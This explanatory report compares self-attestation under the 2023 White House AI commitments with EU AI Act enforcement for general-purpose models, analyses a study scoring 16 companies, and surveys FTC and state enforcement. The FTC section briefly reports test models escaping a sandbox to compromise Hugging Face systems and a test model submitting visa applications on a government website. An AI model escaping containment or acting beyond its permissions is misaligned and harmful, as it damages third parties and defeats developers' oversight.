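# Self-attestation under the 2023 White House AI commitments and EU enforcement of general-purpose AI rules

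## The 2023 commitments and the EU rules for general-purpose AI models

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their most powerful new models for dangers, protect them from theft and publish reports on their capabilities. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. No public body was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The European Union was meanwhile drafting the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Several of these duties overlap with the commitments. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including by imposing fines.

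A self-attestation is a company's own statement, unchecked by anyone else, that it has done what it promised. Verification is a check of that statement by someone outside the company, using evidence the company does not control. A company's report of outside testing can still be self-attestation. If a company says that outside experts spent a month testing whether its new model could help with biological weapons, but it chose the experts, decided what they could see and wrote the account of their findings, readers have only the company's word for the results, even if the experts did excellent work.

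### The text of the 2023 commitments

The original document is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short preface followed by eight numbered commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test new models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do;
2. share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with other companies and with governments;
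3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model) against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build watermarks or similar tools so that users can tell when a sound or an image comes from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
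8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The eight commitments vary a lot in how easily anyone could detect a breach. Commitment 6, the most concrete, calls for a public report on every significant new model release within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations that matter for use, the model's effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. A company may still withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Commitment 3 concerns things outsiders can't see, such as which employees can access the model weights. Under commitment 7, companies "commit generally" to aims like empowering their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what conduct would breach it.

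Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to make the commitments, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. The White House announced eight more companies on 12 September 2023 in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. It announced the last, Apple, on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

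The September group accepted a slightly different text, which differs mainly in the models it covers. In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the same company's most advanced one. That makes sense for a company like Adobe, which might never build anything stronger than GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little about its models. The September text is also softer in places. For example, red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House did not specify which version Apple had accepted.

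This limit applies to commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The other three concern a company's conduct in general. Neither version defines how to measure "overall more powerful", so each company applies the test itself. The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, almost every flagship model of 2026 is in scope. If it means the day of each release, a company that trails its rivals by a few months has promised nothing specific about its next model.

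In both versions, the companies "intend" their commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't give a date or specify whose regulations count. The July preface refers to bipartisan legislation, which suggests American law, but a company could argue that the AI Act now covers many of the same issues and has released it from its commitments.

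The text has almost no provisions for checking compliance. Companies owe their reports to the public, and no authority has a right to receive or question them. Commitment 1 calls for independent experts in red-teaming but sets no rule on who chooses them, and their task is to find flaws in a model, not to audit whether the company has kept its word. None of the eight commitments has a deadline or a sanction for a breach. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House's own preface calls the commitments "only a first step" and adds that new laws, oversight and enforcement will have to follow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), still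 saw "some measure of accountability" in them for the time being. Much of that accountability comes from publicity. OpenAI reprinted the list on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*, which made the promise the company's own public statement.

### Models and providers under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and the AI system around it, such as a language model and the chatbot that people type into. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. This definition and the others in this part come from Article 3 of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprinted with this year's changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini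 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models. A model that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market does not count.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The provider can be based anywhere. A company also counts as a provider if it builds the model into its own product and offers only that product in the EU, according to the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

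Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on a computer). The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission estimated in its questions and answers on the Act that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions.

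Training compute is a crude measure of a model's power, but it is a number, and the 2023 text has none. The provider supplies that number, and the process ordinarily starts with the provider's own notification to the Commission. The notification is due within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of the provider learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that it learns about in some other way.

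### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightholders' reservations of rights. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and the accompanying information public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

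For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* has four more. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes;
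- give the model and the physical infrastructure behind it an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Terms like "adequate" and "state of the art" leave much open to interpretation. Providers may rely on the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU rules.

Of the items on these two lists, providers must publish only the summary of training content. The documentation and incident reports go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must verify that the documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled its duties. If the representative has reason to believe the provider is breaching those duties, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This is close to a routine outside check, although the provider chooses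 the representative, who works largely from the provider's papers.

### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission, and every mention of the Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* contains the provision that gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, a task the Commission entrusts to the AI Office. So the Office's staff prepare a fine, which the Commission then imposes by its own decision.

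National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, but they have no such power over providers of general-purpose models and can only ask the Commission to use its own. The European Commission's *Recital 162* explains that the EU can pool expertise more easily in one place than in 27. Member states have been slow to name their authorities, which gives some support to central enforcement. Marcelin noted that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight member states.

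On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act. With some exceptions, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office will therefore usually supervise a chatbot from a company that trains its own models.

### Where the two overlap

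This matters for watermarks because the EU duty closest to commitment 5 is in an article on AI systems, outside the rules for general-purpose models. The table lists the closest EU match for each commitment.

| 2023 commitment | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Art. 55(1)(a), evaluation and adversarial testing | Systemic-risk models only; no mention of outside testers |
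| 2. Information sharing | Art. 55(1)(c), incident reports (partial match) | Reports go to authorities, not to other companies |
| 3. Protecting weights | Art. 55(1)(d), cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models only; also covers released models |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | No counterpart | |
| 5. Marking AI content | Art. 50(2), machine-readable marking | Applies to AI systems; includes text |
| 6. Public reports | Art. 53(1)(a) and (b), documentation (partial match) | Goes to authorities and to companies building on the model, not to the public |
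| 7. Research on societal risks | No counterpart | |
| 8. AI for society's challenges | No counterpart | |

Three of the 2023 commitments have no equivalent in the EU rules, and two have only a partial one. A company therefore has a weak case if it claims that the AI Act has released it from these five commitments. The loss of public reports would matter most to outsiders. The 2023 text has no equivalent of the copyright policy or the summary of training content that the EU rules require.

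### Five questions for a checker

Judging a company's conduct under the 2023 commitments or the EU rules requires knowing what the company promised or what the law requires, whom the obligation binds, what evidence exists, who may demand more of it, and what follows from a breach. For example, one of the seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023 might release a flagship model worldwide and announce that it has tested whether the model can help with biological weapons.

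Commitment 1 of the 2023 text covers the testing if the model counts as more powerful than the frontier. The evidence is the company's own report and whatever outside testers are free to publish. Nobody can use the commitments to demand more, and they attach no consequence to a false statement, though other American law may.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test models with systemic risk, and it binds any company whose model of this kind is on the EU market. The provider must document the tests. If the AI Office doubts the documentation, it can demand information and access to the model, and the Commission can ultimately impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office prefers to start with technical talks and keeps these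 powers for when talks are not enough. Even a formal demand for documents mostly produces the provider's own account of itself, though the provider can be fined if that account is misleading. The Office gets its own evidence when it tests the model.

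## Checking the 2023 commitments from public evidence

Because no authority can demand documents under the 2023 commitments, outsiders checking a company's compliance must start with what it publishes. The large developers publish technical reports, security policies and model cards (short documents on a model's uses, limits and test results), and several have also described how they carried out their commitments.

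### What the companies reported about themselves

On 22 July 2024, a year after the first announcement, MIT Technology Review published an article by Melissa Heikkilä, who had asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection answered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared her findings with their own in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* By their account, Heikkilä found that the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

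Heikkilä found less in the areas where outsiders would have had the best chance of checking the replies. Those areas all require a company to give something to people outside it, such as a warning to a rival, a payment to a hacker or a report that anyone can read. By contrast, a company can red-team a model or fund research without telling anyone much about it.

Wang and colleagues name eight companies that had also written or spoken publicly about their own conduct under the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The documents cited for Meta and Microsoft were policy statements for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, so not all eight reported specifically on the White House commitments.

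The researchers disagreed with some of the companies' claims. Meta cited its public documents on what its models can and cannot do as information sharing under commitment 2. The researchers accepted those documents as public reporting, but gave points for information sharing only if a company shared something it had not already made public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as proof that it had kept commitment 4. It got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers also complained that many such statements are very general and come without proof.

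The researchers preferred Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, which lists each promise next to what the company has done about it. This format saves a checker a lot of searching and makes omissions easier to spot. The page is still self-attestation, and the researchers note that having one doesn't mean Anthropic meets their standard or the one the White House intended.

### How the researchers scored 16 companies

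Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, picked out 30 passages from the eight commitments that each describe something a company should do, which they call indicators. Two came from commitment 4 and seven from commitment 6. The researchers wrote a criterion for meeting each indicator and refined the criteria during scoring when they found that they disagreed.

Every company got a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A 1 means the researchers found public documents from the company that showed it had done what the passage describes. A 0 means the documents they found did not show this, or they found none.

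The researchers used only what companies had deliberately disclosed by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They first collected each company's main documents by hand. Then, for each company and indicator, they ran a scripted search with the AI search engine Perplexity and read the pages it returned. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

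Only a few points rest on outside records rather than on the company's word alone. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The source for 15 of them is the government's list of members, and for Amazon it is the company's own progress update. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that gave the institute access to their models before and after release.

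Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement. If both scorers had awarded points at random about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly half the pairs, so the result lies about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and to how much detail each company published.

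### Results

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. These figures come from the final versions of the paper. The average is 52% in the first version, from August 2025, and 54% in the abstract of the published conference version.

| Company | Joined | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
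| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| IBM | Sept. 2023 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Nvidia | Sept. 2023 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
| Salesforce | Sept. 2023 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
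| Palantir | Sept. 2023 | 47% | 0% | 100% (by default) | 43% |
| Cohere | Sept. 2023 | 43% | 33% | 0% | 71% |
| Scale AI | Sept. 2023 | 40% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Adobe | Sept. 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Stability AI | Sept. 2023 | 37% | 33% | 0% | 57% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

These totals come from the paper's table of individual scores. The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but the overall average of 53.3% is consistent only with the table's higher figures.

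The six highest-scoring companies were the six that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The researchers also report that companies that made the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that made them in September. This largely reflects the same difference, because the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored below the September average. Part of the Forum members' lead also comes from the scoring method, because membership alone was enough to earn two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that circulates information about risks.

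The averages by commitment differ even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Protecting weights | 3 | 23% |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| 8. AI for society's challenges | 3 | 35% |

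The score for marking AI content is misleadingly high because the researchers gave full marks by default to half of the companies, which had no flagship model that produced sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Apple, which had such models, scored zero because it had announced that it would label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it did.

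Palantir also got full marks by default for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it was not a frontier developer. Half of its 14 points are for things it doesn't do. Going by the reasons given in the paper, so are 36 of the 256 points awarded to all companies. Excluding those points and the indicators they belong to lowers the overall result to just under 50%.

The same default explains why the paper's average for weight security is 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in the table, with ten at zero. The lower average counts Palantir as zero and the higher one counts it as perfect. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest, since the promise hardly applies to it, and gives an average of 18%.

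### From a promise about weights to a score

Commitment 3 includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which the researchers made indicator 10. To meet it, a company must restrict access to model weights to authorised staff who need it for their role. Controls on data or source code do not count, since a company could guard both and still leave the weights open to most of its staff.

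They then looked for a public statement that met the criterion. OpenAI scored 1 because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Inflection had written about restricting access to data and code but not to weights, so it scored 0.

Cohere had said it limited access to "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools" to employees who needed it for their role. This wording is close to the commitment's, and Cohere's weights are presumably stored on that infrastructure. The researchers gave the statement a 0 because securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing the weights.

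Google got a 1 for limiting access to staff with a business need. The cited document describes how Google protects its production services in general, and the stated reason for the score does not mention weights. On the neighbouring indicator, about keeping weights in a secure environment, the researchers gave Google a 0 because it had published nothing about weight security in training its Gemini models. These reasons do not clearly explain why Google passed on access and Cohere failed.

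Anthropic's 0 on the same indicator is also debatable. Its security policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically restrict access to the weights. However, Anthropic had announced that it protects the weights with two-party controls, which prevent one person from acting alone. These controls earned it the point for a secure environment, and a different scorer could reasonably have counted them as a limit on access too.

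Changing a single score would move a company's overall result by only about three percentage points, but its weight security result by 33. The broad ranking, with OpenAI and Anthropic far above Apple, is therefore fairly robust, but a company's score on any one commitment can depend on how someone interpreted a sentence.

Ten companies got zero on all three weight-security indicators, for several reasons. The researchers found nothing relevant from Adobe, Scale AI or Stability AI. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers, and Salesforce sells a service for detecting insider threats, but none of the three had clearly disclosed using these services to protect its own models. Meta had announced an intention but had not shown that it had acted on it. Cohere had described general security practices, but the researchers required something specific to weights.

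The paper does not discuss a further reason, which is that Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of the flagship models on which the researchers scored them. Commitment 3 covers unreleased weights, so it applied to these models only until their release. A zero for Meta is consistent with poor security before Llama 3.3 came out, but it does not indicate a risk of theft afterwards, because the weights were already public.

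### Disclosure and conduct

The scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may do more or less than it discloses. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all scored 0 for detecting insider threats. Companies this large probably had programmes for catching employees who steal trade secrets but had not described them in connection with their AI models, perhaps because a description would help thieves.

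Scores based on public evidence could equally be too generous. Anthropic got the point for insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-threat programme, but nobody tested whether the programme worked. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. They had decided to credit helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

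Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, and that full openness about security could weaken it. They reply that the companies made these promises publicly and have advocated transparency, so it is fair to judge them by what they disclose. They add that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, which suggests that others could publish more without harm. This is a good argument for scoring disclosure, but a low score is not evidence that a company broke its promise.

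Public reporting is the exception, because the companies promised to disclose information. A company that promised to publish test results and has not done so has broken its commitment. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers such as chemical or biological weapons. Five (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had published results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Google and Meta described how they had attacked their models but omitted the results, which the commitment specifically calls for.

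Even these gaps are not all breaches, because the commitment exempts results that would be irresponsible to publish and covers only models within its scope. The researchers scored flagship models because both versions of the text point to models of that kind. But they chose Phi-4 as Microsoft's flagship. Phi-4 is a small model that was never ahead of the industry frontier, so Microsoft could argue that it had not promised a report on it. For Google they list Gemini 1.0, which the company had released a year before the cut-off date and had since replaced.

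Apple joined only five months before the cut-off, which may explain some of its score. Time is a weaker explanation for the gap between the July and September groups, because the September companies had more than 15 months and the July companies had less than two months more. The researchers think it more likely that the July companies' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company can keep a promise by carrying on as before. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got their points for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, where visitors to a hacker conference attacked companies' models. The challenge took place in August 2023, the month before these four companies made the commitments. Meta's two points for helping society rest on web pages from 2022.

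The commitments were vague, so the researchers had to interpret them, and some of their interpretations were stricter than others. Commitment 7 calls for "empowering trust and safety teams". They gave the point only if a company named such a team and showed that it had resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection earned it. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but it didn't qualify because its description covered AI's capabilities and left out its nature, limitations and impact. Companies could earn the point for protecting children through partnerships alone. The researchers say they wanted a minimum standard they could defend without guidance from the White House, and they doubt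 whether commitments this general mean much.

Finally, a 0 can mean that the search missed something. The researchers reviewed hundreds of documents but do not consider their collection complete, because companies take pages down or place them several layers deep in their websites.

### Using the method on a current model

All of this evidence is almost two years old, and the companies have since replaced the models it covers. The scores for OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't show whether either company has kept its promises for the models it sells in December 2026. The method is still usable, and the researchers have published their search scripts and the sources they collected.

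Anyone repeating the exercise could improve it by recording more than a 1 or a 0. If a company has published nothing about insider threats, the entry should be "unknown". If it has released a model within scope without publishing any results of adversarial testing, the entry should be "not done", because the company promised to publish them. Promises that don't apply to a company should be left out of its total, not counted as fully met. Specific company statements, such as OpenAI's about AccessManager, are worth saving with a date, because an evaluator working inside the company might later be able to check them.

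Wang and colleagues recommend that governments negotiating such commitments specify the goal of each one and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to the company or its role in the industry, so that a firm that trains no models does not promise to protect model weights. The White House partly did this in a 2024 set of commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations for their different platforms.

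Finally, the researchers recommend that commitments allow public verification. For example, a company could publish a report six months after joining, saying what it has done about each promise and which of those steps it would not have taken without the commitments. Such reports would have spared the researchers much of their searching and some of their guesswork. But the company would still be reporting on itself, and a reader could confirm a claim about weight security only if someone independent had access to the systems that hold the weights.

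## What can hold a US company to its word

No one can ask a court to order a company to carry out the 2023 commitments. They are not a contract, because the companies got nothing from the White House in exchange, and Congress never made them binding. But they have some indirect legal force, because they are public statements about how the companies make their products, and American law has long punished businesses that mislead their customers.

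### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces it, explained in a 1983 policy statement how it decides whether conduct is deceptive. It has to show three things:

1. The company made a representation or left out something important. An advertisement, a web page or a privacy policy can contain a representation, and an implied claim counts as well as an express one.
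2. The representation was likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone actually believed the claim. Vague praise that nobody takes literally does not qualify.
3. The representation was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though the company can try to show otherwise.

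This test is harder to apply to a promise than to a statement of fact. If a company sincerely promises in 2023 to publish test results and drops the plan in 2025, it has broken its word, but it may not have misled anyone when it made the promise. The FTC has a stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or if it left the promise on its website after it had stopped keeping it.

Many of the agency's privacy cases have involved companies whose practices differed from what they told users. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling people they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing it to become public. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching the settlement order.

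That sequence is typical, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Its privacy orders often also require regular assessments by an outside firm. A similar order could make an AI company's voluntary promise binding and require an outside firm to check compliance, but only after the company had broken the promise.

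Commitment 6, on public reports, is the best candidate of the eight for a deception case, because a missing report is easy to prove. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child could plausibly care whether the company has published its safety tests. Commitment 5, on marking AI-generated sound and images, is also fairly specific and directly concerns users.

Commitments 1 and 4 name definite actions, such as red-teaming by outsiders and rewards for reporting flaws. But a company can satisfy them by doing very little, and few people choose a product because it has a bug bounty. Commitment 3, on protecting model weights, is also specific. The FTC has brought many cases over broken security promises, but most were about customers' own data. The theft of model weights mainly endangers the developer and the public, so the FTC would have to show that customers cared about it when they chose the product.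 It would have the same difficulty with commitment 2, on sharing information with governments and rivals. Commitments 7 and 8 mostly state aims, and a reasonable consumer would not take them as specific promises.

Even under commitment 6, a company could argue in its defence that the model was outside the commitment's scope, that publishing the results would have been irresponsible, that newer regulation had ended the commitment, or that it made the promise to the White House and not to its customers. The last argument is weaker for a company like OpenAI, which reprinted the commitments on its own website.

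The FTC would usually find a company's later, more detailed statements easier to use than its 2023 commitments. For example, OpenAI said that AccessManager controls who can reach its model weights, which is a claim about the present. If that claim were false, the FTC would not need to argue about what OpenAI had intended in 2023.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now investigating AI companies, apparently on other grounds. It launched the probe in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and confirmed it on 30 September. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised systems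 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the demands, that each was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

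Then, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

None of these reports mentions the 2023 commitments. The FTC's interest in marketing and privacy policies suggests it is looking for misleading statements to customers, which would be a deception case based on claims newer and more specific than the commitments. The incidents fit better under the other half of Section 5, which covers unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's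 benefits. An unfairness case would not require a broken promise. This matters for the incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, because the owners of those websites may never have read anything the developer published.

The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and politics may affect that choice. Walker reported that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny.

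State attorneys general can act under their own states' consumer protection laws without the FTC. A group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Compulsory reports to the federal government

For almost 15 months, the federal government could also demand information that the 2023 commitments had left to the companies to disclose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological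 sequence data, it was 10²³.

These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Much of this information fell under commitments 1 and 3. The companies still wrote the reports themselves, and the reports went to the government, not the public. But refusing to answer could now lead to prosecution as well as bad publicity, because wilful failure to comply with the Defense Production Act is a crime.

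President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its proposed rule for quarterly reports. The revocation did not cancel the 2023 commitments, which did not depend on the order.

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration itself began to demand reports. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a new pledge at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Walker described its rules as similar to what the companies were already doing. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Officials replied with a "not optional" requirement that all AI companies immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm.

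Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the officials had not explained how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The officials' statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies but cites no law. At least on paper, the demand is weaker than the order Trump revoked.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

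California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with false safety claims more directly than Section 5 does. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

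The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company also violates the law if it fails to follow its framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

This removes two of the difficulties with the FTC's test. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a claim mattered to anyone's purchase, and a company can't defend itself by arguing that it meant to keep its promise when it made it. However, the law binds a company to its own framework, not to the 2023 commitments, and a company that wants to avoid violations can write a modest one. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from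 a single incident, so the definition wouldn't cover a false claim about watermarks.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. These developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

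Federal law could displace, or pre-empt, both statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, so pre-empting either one would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

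People were still debating proposals in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) did not think a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. His comparison assumes that the state laws would stand if Congress did nothing. A later federal statute or court ruling may have overridden them, so anyone relying on them would need to check.

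### Evaluators inside the companies

An attorney general who suspects that a safety claim is false still needs evidence, and most of it is inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, partly so they could check whether the company was keeping its commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

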